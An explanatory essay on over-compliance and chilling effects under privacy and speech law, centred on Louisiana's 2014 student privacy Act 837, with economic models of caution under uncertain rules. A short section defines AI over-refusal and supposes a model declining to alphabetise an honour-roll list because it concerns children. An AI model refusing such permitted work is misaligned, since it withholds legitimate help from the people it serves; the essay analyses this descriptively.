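# Over-compliance and chilling effects: what strict data rules did to cautious institutions, and what that implies for AI safety rules

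## What is over-compliance, and how does it differ from obeying a law that forbids too much?

Over-compliance means avoiding conduct that a rule allows, or adding burdens that it does not require, to reduce the risk of liability under it. Banks over-comply with economic sanctions, publishers with libel law, and hospitals and schools with privacy law. Legislatures have begun to pass safety rules for artificial intelligence, so the companies, schools and clinics that build or use AI models must also decide how much caution to add beyond what the rules require.

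At the end of term, a secretary at a hypothetical school has a list of forty pupils with top marks. The town newspaper has printed such a list every term for years, but a state privacy law has just come into force, with a fine for improper disclosure of pupils' records. Nobody in the office is certain whether publishing an honour roll counts as improper disclosure, so the secretary doesn't send the list to the newspaper.

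If the law allowed the office to publish the list, not publishing it was over-compliance. Publishing it only after collecting forty signed forms that the law did not require would also be over-compliance. The secretary held back because of a *chilling effect*, which occurs when fear of a rule, its penalties or the cost of a dispute deters lawful conduct. Over-compliance and chilling effects usually go together, but an office can over-comply without fear, because one blanket ban is less work than forty separate decisions.

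Suppose instead that the law did forbid sharing the list. Its drafters had data brokers in mind, but they banned giving any pupil's name to any outsider. The secretary who withholds the list is obeying the law, and the fault lies in the rule. This fault is called *overbreadth*, which means that a rule forbids conduct its makers did not mean to forbid or had no good reason to forbid. Newspaper readers cannot tell overbreadth from over-compliance, because the honour roll is missing in both cases.

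The company that runs the school's online gradebook might stop offering its product in that state instead of adapting it, which is *service withdrawal*. An office that illegally sends the newspaper the pupils' home addresses shows *under-compliance*, or doing less than a rule requires. Legislators usually have under-compliance in mind when they set a penalty.

Much of this vocabulary comes from American free-speech law. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote of a chill in 1952, in a case about Oklahoma's loyalty oath for public employees. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave the standard account, in which fear of punishment deters people from an activity. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, calls the conventional account narrow and empirically weak. He argues that people under threat mostly conform to what they take the norm to be, rather than fall silent.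 A school that copies a neighbouring district's consent form without asking whether the law requires one fits his description better than Schauer's.

Overbreadth has a stricter meaning in American courts than in ordinary use. A court will strike down a law as overbroad if it restricts substantially more speech than the Constitution permits. It will hear the challenge even from someone whose own speech the state could lawfully punish, because the people the law has silenced may never sue. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the Texas Law Review, contrasts overbreadth with vagueness, which leaves people unsure what a law forbids. A defendant can challenge any criminal law as vague, but overbreadth applies only to free speech. A law can be overbroad without being vague if it clearly forbids too much speech.

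For institutions, the closest thing to an official definition of over-compliance comes from sanctions policy. In *Secondary sanctions, civil and criminal penalties for circumvention of sanctions regimes*, a report to the UN Human Rights Council, Douhan (2022) describes it as "self-imposed restraints that go beyond the restrictions mandated by sanctions". The motives she lists include avoiding accidental violations, protecting a reputation and saving on compliance costs. A later UN definition, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Balancing Sanctions and Human Rights* (2025), puts the fear of penalties for inadvertent breaches first.

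### Three privacy laws

Louisiana's Act 837 (Louisiana Legislature, *House Bill No. 1076*, 2014) barred public school employees from sharing information that identified a student, including the student's full name, unless a parent gave written permission or one of a few exceptions applied. A violation could bring six months in prison or a fine of up to $10,000.

The US health privacy rule governs how health insurers and most hospitals and doctors may use and disclose information about identifiable patients. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The rule requires disclosure only to patients who ask for their own records and to HHS when it investigates. It permits many other disclosures, including sharing for treatment, but does not require them.

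The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers personal data across the private sector and most of the public sector. EUR-Lex's *General data protection regulation (GDPR)* notes that the law also binds companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the Council of the EU's *Data protection regulation*.

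Such a penalty frightens a careful person more if it covers honest mistakes. A *mental-state requirement* limits a penalty to people who acted knowingly, recklessly or carelessly. Act 837 included one for contractors handling student data, who faced punishment for breaking the contracting provisions "knowingly and willingly". The general penalty, which would reach a school secretary, covered anyone who "violates any provision" and contained no such words. A court might have read a mental-state requirement into it, but the secretary could hardly count on that.

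A *safe harbour* protects anyone who follows stated steps or acts in good faith. HIPAA, for example, does not restrict health information that no longer identifies anyone. One accepted way to meet that standard is to remove a specified set of identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, household members and employers. A hospital that does this may share the remaining data, provided it has no actual knowledge that the data could identify the patient. A *counter-duty* is a legal duty to share, serve or answer, which makes excessive caution a violation too. HIPAA's two required disclosures are counter-duties, so a hospital cannot defend refusing a patient her own records as caution.

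### Telling the cases apart

Three questions determine which category a case such as a missing honour roll belongs to. Did the rule forbid the conduct? Did the institution stop doing it? Would the institution have stopped without the rule? The right remedy depends on the answers.

| Did the rule forbid it? | Did the institution stop? | Would it have stopped anyway? | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
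| Yes, as its makers intended | Yes | No | Compliance | None |
| Yes, though its makers had no such aim | Yes | No | Overbreadth | Amend the law |
| No | Yes | No | Over-compliance | Correct the reading, or reduce the fear |
| No | Yes | Yes | An unrelated decision | None in the law |
| Yes | No | n/a | Under-compliance | Enforce the law, or amend it if it is overbroad |

Misdiagnosing the problem leads to the wrong remedy. If the law really does forbid honour rolls, a reassuring circular from the education department still leaves the secretary exposed to the fine. If the law allows them, an amendment may achieve no more than a clear explanation would have, and it adds a new clause that lawyers must interpret.

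Statutes do not always make clear what they forbid, and within months Louisiana both amended its student data law and issued an opinion interpreting it. Read literally, Act 837 of 2014 covered a list of names sent to a newspaper, since a newspaper is a private entity and a full name was protected information. Its sponsor, Representative John Schroder, said he had never meant to stop team rosters or displays of student names, which makes this look like overbreadth. In 2015 he carried an amendment, Act 228. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2015) records that it protected staff access to student records in accordance with a school board's own policy. The state's attorney general then issued an opinion. LeJeune reported in *AG opines in favor of student coverage* that, according to the opinion, the law had not expressly prohibited the common uses and boards could allow them by adopting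 a suitable policy. That reasoning treats the problem largely as a misreading of the law. The literal text of 2014 fits the sponsor's remedy better than the attorney general's reasoning, but a school that had to decide before either man acted could not know which view would prevail.

We usually have most trouble establishing whether the institution would have stopped anyway. The newspaper may have been cutting pages, and the honour roll might have ended whatever the legislature did. Timing doesn't settle the question, because institutions sometimes pull back before a rule is in place or stay away after it has gone. Douhan describes large international banks that had worked in Iran before sanctions and declined to restore their business there after the sanctions eased in 2016, which she counts as overcompliance. But some of those banks may have found better business elsewhere, and we can't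 tell the reason from a closed branch alone.

### When extra caution is sensible

Being more cautious than the law requires can be right. Suppose one of the forty pupils has moved to town with her mother to escape a violent father. The law lets the school print her name, but the school should leave it out. A secretary who does so has judged the harm better than lawmakers could.

Economists have a way of putting this exactly. In the model of Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, an actor chooses a level of risky conduct, *x*. Here it could stand for how much pupil information a school gives out. More of it brings the actor a benefit B(*x*) and imposes an expected cost L(*x*) on other people. The best level for society, *x\**, is the one that makes B(*x*) − L(*x*) as large as possible, and there the last unit of benefit just equals the last unit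 of harm:

B′(*x\**) = L′(*x\**)

The law sets a limit, *z*, which may differ from *x\**. A school that stops short of *z* has done more than the law requires, but Calfee and Craswell speak of overcompliance only when the actor falls below *x\**. If the legislature was too lenient and set *z* above *x\**, a school between the two has gone beyond its legal duty and is still giving out too much. Showing that an institution over-complied in the legal sense therefore does not show whether anyone is worse off. That depends on what the public lost when the conduct stopped and what harm it avoided.

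Caution can also be reasonable when nobody can see where the line runs. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) describes an asymmetry that appears once a regulator has ruled. A firm on the right side of the line pays nothing, whether it cleared the line by an inch or a mile, but for a firm on the wrong side it matters whether the violation was slight or egregious. Before the ruling, then, a step back buys something real: it lowers the chance of having crossed the line, and the likely sanction if the firm did cross it. An institution that takes that step has not misread anything. If the public loses by it, the thing to fix is the uncertainty. (Why institutions often step back much further than this reasoning would justify is a question of incentives and psychology.)

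### Developers, deployers and refusals

With AI, the company that builds a model (the *developer*) can hold back, and so can whoever offers or uses it in a product, school, clinic or business (the *deployer*). The model can also decline to do what a user has asked, which is called a *refusal*. An *over-refusal* is the refusal of a harmless, permitted request. The *false refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that a model or filter refuses.

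Suppose the secretary decides to print the honour roll after all and asks an AI model to put the forty names in alphabetical order, and the model declines because the list concerns children. The developer may have trained it to be cautious with minors' data, the education company that sells the product to schools may have added a filter, or the district may have switched on the strictest setting. Each of them could have acted out of fear of a law or for an unrelated reason, such as bad press. A needless refusal therefore may not be evidence of over-compliance with a rule, and someone has to ask the three questions of each party separately.

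### The trouble with counting what nobody did

A disclosure that breaks the law leaves a record, a complaint and sometimes a victim, but a school that withholds an honour roll it could lawfully publish leaves almost no trace. This is the main weakness of the evidence on over-compliance, and the courts that rely most on the idea of chill have not fixed it. *Measuring the Chilling Effect* (Canes-Wrone and Dorf, 2015) observes that the US Supreme Court has never tried to detect or measure the effects on which its free-speech doctrines rest. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, the Court struck down a California requirement that charities report their large donors to the state, because it might deter people from associating with them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the challengers did not have to show any actual burden. According to *Chill*, neither side offered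 a test for how much proof a claim of chill needs.

Canes-Wrone and Dorf found a way to measure one chilling effect, and their method shows how difficult such measurement is. They could find no data on the amount of speech before and after a restrictive law, so they studied abortion, for which a federal agency had published counts by state and stage of pregnancy since 1990. Many states banned late abortions, but none of the bans applied before twenty weeks. If the bans had affected only the abortions they prohibited, the share of abortions in weeks sixteen to twenty should have held steady or risen. Instead, it fell by about 0.7 percentage points when a state adopted a ban, after the researchers controlled for the number of providers, public opinion, other abortion laws and nationwide trends. The share before week sixteen rose, which suggests that some patients had abortions earlier than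 they otherwise would have. The estimate relies on only eight states that changed their laws during the period, but it does measure a decline in conduct that was still lawful.

The study needed a sharp legal line, an agency that counted cases on both sides of it, and states that changed their laws while others did not. All three are rarely available for privacy law. No agency counts the honour rolls that schools never sent to newspapers. HIPAA set national standards and the GDPR set rules for the whole EU, so neither left an unaffected neighbouring state for comparison.

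Researchers therefore fall back on surveys and anecdotes. A hospital manager who says in a survey that "HIPAA" stopped a disclosure may mean the federal rule, the hospital's stricter policy or a colleague's vague memory of a training session, and an institution that dislikes a rule has a motive to blame it. Anecdotes can also mislead. A Louisiana superintendent asked StateScoop, "How are you going to have a yearbook?" The remark is good evidence of alarm, but it does not establish that any school went without a yearbook. The article also wrongly described the law, Act 837, as a ban on collecting more than two pieces of identifying information without consent. The Act referred to linked pieces of information to define what identifies a person, and its limits on collection applied to thirteen listed subjects, such as religion and gun ownership. In sanctions cases, anecdotes can be hard to obtain,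 and Douhan notes that people sometimes share such information with her only informally.

AI refusals are in one respect easier to study than over-compliance by institutions, because a researcher can send a model the same harmless request a thousand times and count how often it declines. That count doesn't include clinics that never bought the model because they feared a new AI law.

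## Why would an institution do more than the law requires?

A school may be sure that the law lets it publish an honour roll and still decide not to, because a court might disagree. Schauer based his account of the chilling effect on this uncertainty. Courts make mistakes, so a rational person who "knows" that a planned act is lawful must still allow for the chance that a judge will find otherwise. Schauer called the theory a branch of decision theory, because the person weighs the value of the act against the size and likelihood of a mistaken punishment.

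Defending lawful conduct in court can also be expensive. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court limited libel suits by public officials. Justice William Brennan wrote that critics of officials might hold back statements they correctly believed were true, because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying. Such people "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". Schauer distinguished this effect from the ordinary and welcome effect of a penalty, which is to deter people from doing what the law forbids. Most penalties deter some lawful conduct as well as unlawful conduct.

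Fear of making a mistake explains why a school might do less than the law allows, but not how much less, or why other institutions respond to an unclear law by ignoring it.

### When nobody knows where the line is

Calfee and Craswell showed that the same uncertainty about a legal limit can lead people to do either more or less than the law requires. One of their examples is a railway whose engines throw sparks into neighbouring fields. Running more trains or spending less on spark arresters raises the risk *x*, which brings the railway a benefit B(*x*) and the farmers an expected cost L(*x*). If the railway knew the legal limit, and the limit matched the socially best level *x\**, it would take exactly that much risk.

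Suppose instead that the railway learns the limit only after a fire, when a court decides what was reasonable. Write F(*x*) for the probability that the court's limit turns out to be lower than the risk the railway took, in which case the railway pays for all the damage. Its expected profit is then

B(*x*) − F(*x*)L(*x*)

and at the socially best level, a little more risk changes that profit at the rate

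[1 − F(*x\**)]L′(*x\**) − F′(*x\**)L(*x\**)

The first term weakens the railway's incentive to take care, because the court may not find it liable and so it expects to pay for only part of any extra damage it causes. The second term strengthens that incentive. Taking slightly more risk raises the railway's chance of losing the case, and if it loses, it must pay for every burnt field, including those that would have burnt even if it had just met the standard. The railway over-complies if the second term is larger.

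That second term exists only because the penalty jumps when the railway crosses the legal line. If courts charged the railway only for the damage beyond what a lawful level of risk would have caused, crossing the line slightly would cost it almost nothing. The term would vanish, and Calfee and Craswell show that the railway would then only ever under-comply. In their model, then, an unclear line causes over-compliance only if the penalty for crossing it slightly is heavy.

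Calfee and Craswell worked through a case in which courts were equally likely to be too strict or too lenient, and found that defendants would still over-comply unless the best level of risk was close to zero. Earlier writers had suggested that legal errors would distort behaviour only if courts leaned one way. Calfee and Craswell also showed that risk aversion makes defendants more cautious. A small clinic that one fine could close has more reason to be risk-averse than a hospital chain that could absorb the fine.

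### A worked example

The two pulls are easier to see with numbers. Let *x* now measure care instead of risk, and let each unit of care cost the institution one unit of money. The institution is liable if its care falls below a standard that it cannot observe in advance. It expects the standard to be about 10, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The chance that someone enforces the rule against an institution that has fallen short is *q*. The penalty is *D*, and it is the same for a narrow miss as for gross neglect. The institution chooses *x* to minimise

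*x* + *qD* · P(standard > *x*)

With *s* = 2, *q* = 1 and *D* = 100, an institution that takes 10 units of care has an even chance of paying 100, so its total expected cost is 60. With 12 units, the chance of paying drops to 16% and the total expected cost to 28. With 14 units, the chance is about 2% and the total is 16. The total is lowest at about 14.9 units, beyond which extra care costs more than it saves. The institution therefore takes almost 50% more care than the law probably requires.

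| Uncertainty (*s*) | Chance of enforcement (*q*) | Penalty (*D*) | Care chosen | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 13.6 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Dividing the uncertainty by four removes most of the surplus care, while dividing the penalty by four removes only about a quarter of it. The reason is visible in the solution. Whenever the institution takes any care at all, it chooses

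*x* = 10 + *s* · √(2 ln(*qD* / (*s*√(2π))))

The uncertainty multiplies the whole safety margin, while the penalty enters only through the square root of a logarithm, which flattens its effect. On a bell curve, very high standards are so unlikely that a few more units of care make the penalty very unlikely, however large it is. Raising the penalty a thousandfold, from 100 to 100,000, would raise care only from 14.9 to 18.9.

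Lowering the penalty *D* gradually reduces care to about 12.9 units, but once *D* is below about 14, the institution does better to take no care and accept the penalty. So while *s* stays at 2, no value of *D* produces the 11.5 units of care that a clearer rule would.

The costs in the last column of the table help determine whether a maker withdraws a product. A product that earns its maker 13 is worth keeping under the clear rule, which costs the maker 11.6, but not under the vague one, which costs 15.6. Legal bills that more care cannot reduce add to the pressure to withdraw, because the maker can avoid them only by no longer offering the product.

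Baker and Raskolnikov, whose research the CLS Blue Sky Blog summarised, note that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. They also find that doubt about what the law demands hurts a firm if regulators pursue or punish the worst violations hardest, but doubt about how many inspectors the regulator can afford does not. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, warns that arguments for legal certainty are rarely neutral about who gains, so a company that asks for a clear rule may mostly want a lenient one.

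Weak enforcement reverses the result. With *q* = 0.1, an institution that takes no care faces an expected penalty of 10. If it is careful, the lowest total it can reach is about 13.6, made up of 12.4 units of care and an expected penalty of 1.2, so it takes no care. Care drops abruptly from 12.9 units to zero when the chance of enforcement falls to about 14%. At *q* = 0.1, making the rule clearer does not change the institution's choice. With *s* = 0.5, the total from being careful is about 11.2, which is still more than 10.

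Different beliefs about enforcement could therefore lead one office to over-comply with a vague rule and another to ignore it, even if both face the same penalty. But the example doesn't yet explain why an office that has never heard of anyone being fined under a rule would still avoid anything the rule might cover.

### When someone else pays for the caution

The worked example assumes that the institution bears all the harm from its own caution. In practice, most of that harm often falls on others. A school that withholds its honour roll from the newspaper loses almost nothing, while the pupils and the newspaper's readers lose out.

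If a unit of care costs the institution a tenth of what it did before and enforcement stays weak, at *q* = 0.1, the institution goes back to 14.9 units. Dividing the cost of care by ten affects its choice in exactly the same way as multiplying the expected penalty by ten, so the lower cost cancels out the weak enforcement. A barely enforced rule can therefore produce a lot of over-compliance if the people who decide don't bear the cost of what they withhold.

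In one version of this, which American free-speech scholars call *collateral censorship*, someone who controls a channel, such as a bookshop or a newspaper, suppresses another person's speech for fear of being liable for it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller under an ordinance that punished sellers for stocking an obscene book even if they did not know what was in it. The Court reasoned that a bookseller under that rule would tend to stock only the books he had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books along with obscene ones. The *Times* was in a similar position in *Sullivan*, where the official sued it over an advertisement that a civil rights committee had paid for. A newspaper that turns down a risky advertisement loses only the fee, even though its decision keeps the committee from reaching its readers.

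Hospitals and schools are in a similar position with other people's information, and so is an AI developer deciding how readily its model refuses requests. The imbalance is smaller where the people who lose out are paying customers who can go elsewhere, because an institution that turns them away soon loses revenue.

### The person who has to sign

An institution's decision usually falls to one person, whose risks differ from the institution's. If a school secretary sends out the honour roll without incident, nobody thanks her, but if a parent complains, she may be blamed because her name is on the email. If she withholds the list, she may get a few disappointed phone calls, which she can respectably answer by citing privacy law. A *defensive decision* is one that people make to protect themselves although they believe another choice would serve the organisation or its clients better. In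 defensive medicine, for example, a doctor may order a scan that the patient probably doesn't need because a missed diagnosis could lead to a lawsuit.

In the example, *D* is therefore the penalty the secretary expects for herself, including a reprimand or the loss of her job, even if the fine is trivial to an insured school district. A law that threatens individual employees, as Louisiana's did, raises *D* directly.

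Researchers have studied defensive decisions largely by asking managers and doctors how often they make them. The answers are hard to interpret because a doctor who wants to change malpractice law has a reason to exaggerate, and a manager who takes pride in sound judgement has a reason to deny making such decisions. These surveys can show that the motive of self-protection is familiar, but not how many lawful disclosures it prevented.

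### Advice that overstates the risk

The secretary probably did not work out the chance of enforcement. She heard about it from a district lawyer, a compliance officer, a trainer or a company selling consent-form software. All of them have some reason to overstate it. A lawyer will seldom hear again about a lawful disclosure she warned against, but will certainly hear about an unlawful one she approved. If the danger looks large, a compliance department can defend its budget more easily and the software company sells more forms. Even a scrupulous adviser may overestimate the chance, because the trade press reports fines and not the thousands of disclosures that led to nothing.

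A modest exaggeration of the chance of enforcement can change how much care an institution takes. In the worked example, with care at its original price, an institution that correctly puts the chance at one in ten takes no care. If its lawyer says the chance is one in five, it takes 13.3 units. The public may gain from the exaggeration if the institution would otherwise have ignored a sensible rule. The exaggeration does harm when the institution would have complied anyway.

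Advisers do not always lean towards caution, either. A company's lawyer who blocks every new product will lose the client, and some advisers make a good living by finding what a rule permits. Whether advisers overstate legal risk probably depends on whether they answer to people who want to act or to people who want to avoid trouble.

### Doing what the neighbours do

Penney, who sees chilling effects mostly as conformity, doubts that people weigh legal risks in this way at all. He points to extensive research showing that people often do not know the law, and do not calculate carefully when they do. He also cites a review in which the effects of deterrence were "modest to negligible". He argues that when a law is unclear, people are unsure how to act, so they look to others.

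In the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a stationary point of light in a dark room, where such a light appears to move, and asked how far it had moved. Alone, people gave widely varying answers. In groups of three, answering aloud, they settled on similar distances, and they kept to the group's answer when they later judged alone, even though no penalty was involved. Psychologists distinguish two motives for such conformity, the desire to be right and the desire to avoid disapproval. A school that copies its neighbour's consent form has both motives. It wants the correct answer, and nobody can easily criticise a superintendent for doing what every other superintendent did.

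Penney's own evidence comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney examined monthly views of 48 articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "Al Qaeda", from January 2012 to August 2014. After removing one outlying article, he found that views dropped suddenly by about 694,000, or 25%, that June, and that the monthly trend changed from rising to falling. Reading Wikipedia was legal, and he found no news reports of anyone being arrested for it, so he concludes that fear of legal punishment cannot explain the drop.

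The drop looks real, since views of the 34 infrastructure articles he used for comparison showed no significant change that month. A second comparison group, of the most popular articles, varied too much from month to month to be of much use. It is less clear whether the drop counts against Schauer. A reader who worries about ending up on a watch list is still weighing a risk, even if the risk is not a fine, and the page views don't show whether readers stayed away because of that worry or because they wanted to seem normal.

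Penney's account is hard to apply to institutions because much of the deterrence research he cites concerns individuals, often offenders, who had no legal advice. A hospital employs people whose job is to know the rules and estimate the penalties, so the account may fit it less well. It probably fits a school office with no lawyer better.

Deterrence and conformity can also work together. Conformity explains how a practice spreads but not why the first office adopted it. One nervous lawyer might draft a consent form for fear of a fine, and fifty districts might copy it without sharing that fear. Districts can just as easily copy neighbours that ignore the rule. Penney still thinks deterrence matters when enforcement targets particular people, and he predicts that personalised threats chill most. If he is right, a regulator's letter to a named school should have more effect than the same words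 in a statute.

### Can a claim of chill justify a precise rule?

In *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect* (2013), Kendrick accepts that laws chill lawful speech but questions what courts can base on that fact. American law often makes a speaker's liability depend on state of mind. For example, a public official who sues for libel must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The usual defence of this rule is that false and defamatory statements do not deserve protection for their own sake, but publishers who had to pay for every honest error would hold back true statements as well. Courts therefore protect some falsehoods to give true speech "breathing space".

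To justify choosing one mental-state requirement over another because it chills less speech, a court would have to know how much people would say under each. At least one of those situations does not exist, and the difference between them may be slight. Kendrick argues that the available evidence is too coarse for this comparison and that courts will inevitably invoke chilling effects inconsistently.

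The cases in *Chill* support her claim. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the Supreme Court did not let lawyers and journalists sue, though they said that the threat of government surveillance had led them to avoid confidential conversations by phone. In *Meese v. Keene*, it let a film exhibitor sue because showing films the government had labeled "political propaganda" might damage his reputation. *Chill* finds no good reason why the exhibitor had the better claim.

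In *Free Speech and Speaker's Intent*, a reply to a later article by Kendrick, Alexander (2015) argues that a speaker's state of mind should matter only to the extent that punishing that speaker would chill others. If Alexander is right about the justification and Kendrick is right about the evidence, courts are largely guessing when they choose between carelessness and recklessness as the legal standard.

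In the worked example, a difference of two percentage points in the chance of enforcement can decide whether the institution takes any care at all. No legislature knows that chance so precisely, so its guesses could be badly wrong. Drafters can use calculations like this to get an idea of which changes are likely to matter, but not to establish that a fine of $5,000 will produce the right amount of caution and a fine of $10,000 too much.

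But Kendrick's objection is less damaging to an ordinary statute than to a constitutional rule. A legislature doesn't need an estimate of the chilling effect to decide that jailing a secretary for an honest mistake is unfair.

### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations differ on what would make a cautious institution change its behaviour. If institutions weigh penalties, an authoritative ruling that honour rolls are lawful should bring many of them back quickly, even in districts whose neighbours still don't publish them. A smaller fine should have less effect. If institutions mainly follow one another, the ruling might do little until a respected district started publishing again, and caution should cluster among districts that attend the same meetings or use the same form. Clusters alone wouldn't prove imitation, though, because districts that share a lawyer would also behave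 alike.

What an office continues to share would show whether it is cautious partly because caution causes it little trouble. If a school stops giving names to the newspaper but keeps giving the same names to the company that runs its gradebook, and the law treats the two alike, the school can hardly be acting on a general belief about what the law forbids, since it has stopped only the sharing that outsiders alone want. To test for defensive decisions, a researcher could find districts that moved the decision from the secretary to the school board, or promised to cover employees' legal costs, while the law stayed the same, and check whether their sharing changed. To test for inflated advice, the researcher could ask lawyers and trainers how likely enforcement is and compare their answers with the public record of cases.

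Real reforms rarely allow such clean comparisons, because an amendment that lowers a fine also attracts publicity, gives lawyers a new text to cite and makes publishing names seem normal again. A regulator could learn more by randomly assigning schools to three groups. The first would get a letter explaining that the law allows honour rolls, the second would get the same letter with a true statement that most nearby schools already publish theirs, and the third would get nothing. If the first letter brought the lists back, uncertainty about the law had probably kept schools from publishing them. If only the second letter did, Penney's explanation would be the better one.

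## What happened in Louisiana's schools after the 2014 student privacy law?

The law grew out of a dispute over inBloom, a service that would store school districts' records and link them for teachers and administrators. Louisiana was one of nine states that had agreed to pilot it. As the launch approached, parents wanted to know who would see the data and why, and officials had not prepared an answer. After a contentious board meeting in 2013, the state superintendent, John White, admitted that the storage of student data "isn't something we have really talked about in public" (Anderson, 2019, *The Emergence of Data Privacy Conversations and State Responses*). White withdrew Louisiana from the project, and the other states and districts pulled out too.

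Parents stayed worried. According to FedScoop's *Are student privacy laws hurting students?*, Representative John Schroder said that parents had driven his bill because they feared new standardised tests would give outside companies their children's records. Many other states were considering similar restrictions. In 2014, legislators in 36 states introduced 110 bills on education data, 79 of which would have banned some kind of collection or use.

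Louisiana passed two student privacy laws in 2014, and Act 837 caused far more trouble than Act 677. Act 677 required districts to publish their contracts with companies that received student data, along with a complete list of the data. Schroder, whose bill became Act 837, later wrote that this had "presented a roadmap to hackers", and in 2015 the legislature moved the details from the districts' websites to their main offices.

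### What the Act forbade

The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 17:3914* (2014), enacted as Act 837, protected any information that could identify, contact or locate one person, "on its own or with other information". The examples included a full name, anything "linked or linkable" to an individual, and "two or more pieces of information" that together could reasonably reveal who someone was. Reporters focused on the last example, but it hardly mattered for most school business because a full name was enough by itself. It would matter for a programme that printed a player's number and height without the name.

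From 1 June 2015, no public school employee could provide such information to any outside person or organisation, or even to a school board member. The exceptions were narrow. A parent or adult student could authorise in writing the release of particular information to a particular recipient. Records could follow a student to a new school, and state auditors could check enrolment. The state education department could receive data only if nobody could identify a student from it. A school board could also send records to a company without a parent's signature, under a contract with privacy and security terms.

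The exceptions in Act 837 did not include newspapers, football programmes or welfare agencies. The federal student-records law, FERPA, lets schools publish names, honours and team rosters as "directory information" unless a parent objects, but the Act had no equivalent.

The general penalty of up to six months' imprisonment or a $10,000 fine had no mental-state requirement. Breaking the contracting provisions carried up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both, but only for a knowing violation. The drafters also put "knowingly and willingly" into a clause about people who receive student records and fail to keep them confidential. Leaving those words out of the general penalty therefore looks deliberate, and a court would have had less reason to add them. On the face of the text, a secretary who accidentally sent out the wrong list was easier to convict than a software company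 that did the same.

Published accounts overstated the law's restrictions and penalties. FedScoop reported that any offender could get three years in prison, although an official digest, the Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 837*, had tied that term to contractors. Anderson wrote that anyone who wilfully broke the law could get three years. An editorial in a local newspaper, Bogalusa Daily News' *Legislators need to think before they act* (2015), said that schools could not release students' names "for any reason", overlooking the exception for written consent. Polonetsky and Vance, of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, wrote that parents had to approve nearly any collection of student data, but the Act only stopped schools from demanding information on certain subjects. They were right that even accidental violations could bring fines and jail. Staff in a number of schools had told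 them they were afraid.

A school office was more likely to read the newspaper than the statute. An office that believed every mistake carried three years in prison was guarding against a penalty the legislature had never set for it.

### The form that did not come back

The law first affected scholarships. Until 2014, the state automatically considered high school students for its main scholarship, the Taylor Opportunity Program for Students (TOPS), as the Louisiana Department of Education's *Act 837 and Parental Consent* (2014) explained to districts. Under the new law, schools had to send a form each year to the parents of students in grades eight to twelve. Without a parent's signature, a school could not send a student's name, birth date, social security number and transcript to the Louisiana Office of Student Financial Assistance (LOSFA) or to the state's colleges.

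The department told districts to record each parent's answer as a Y or an N, and its system converted a blank to "No". Districts were to reset the answers on the first day of every school year. In the same guidance, the department told schools to keep giving information to military and college recruiters unless a parent opted out. So in 2014–15, if a parent ignored all the paperwork, recruiters could get the child's details but the scholarship office could not.

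Many parents did not return the consent form. A technology supervisor in Pointe Coupee Parish (the equivalent of a county) told FedScoop that parents seldom said no, but that failing to return the form was "an automatic denial". She had already had teachers visit homes to collect signatures. The form covered only colleges in Louisiana, so the school board's lawyer in Rapides Parish worked on another one to let the district send transcripts out of state.

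Schools that treated silence as refusal were obeying the rule, not over-complying, because it forbade them to share the data without written consent. The drafters knew this could put scholarships at risk, and they required every form to warn, in bold type, that withholding consent might prevent a successful application for aid. They chose to protect privacy by default and accepted that some families would lose out through inattention. That may be a bad trade, but a clearer explanation of the law would not have changed it.

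LOSFA's *TOPS Bulletin T2014-6* (2014) told schools that students aged 18 or over must sign the form themselves. Two weeks later, LOSFA's *TOPS Bulletin T2014-8* (2014) stated that the Act "does not apply" to these students. The agency supplied a form for them anyway because it understood that there was "concern" about sending their data without consent. If the second bulletin was right, schools were collecting unnecessary signatures with the agency's help. But the worried schools may have read the law more accurately than the agency did. The Act's general ban, due to start the following June, made an exception for information that an adult student had authorised in writing, which implies that the ban otherwise covered adults.

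In 2015 the legislature softened the rule with Act 228, which made consent last until a parent withdrew it in writing. On its first form, LOSFA had warned parents who refused that their child's eligibility "cannot be determined", but on the form in its *TOPS Bulletin T2015-5* (2015) it warned only that the evaluation "will be delayed". In 2018 the legislature passed Act 241, which let parents choose separately whether to share data with LOSFA, with colleges and with the Board of Regents, the state's higher-education authority. In its *TOPS Bulletin* (2018), LOSFA told schools to collect the form again from every family, including those who had already signed. As of 2026, parents still had to complete a form before their child could use the TOPS tracking service (LOSFA, 2026).

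There seem to be no published figures for unreturned forms or lost scholarships. Two weeks before it began assessing the graduates of 2015, LOSFA (2015) told parents who had refused or forgotten to sign the form how they could still do so, but it gave no counts. Thousands of students could have lost their awards because of the form, or only a few, or it could mostly have caused delay.

### Hallway art, yearbooks and the summer of 2015

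In early 2015, before the ban on sharing took effect, school officials were asking whether they could still print a yearbook or put a student's name on a billboard. Schroder was meeting with them to "work out any kinks". He told FedScoop that it would be "ridiculous" if schools could not hang a piece of art with a student's name on it in a hallway.

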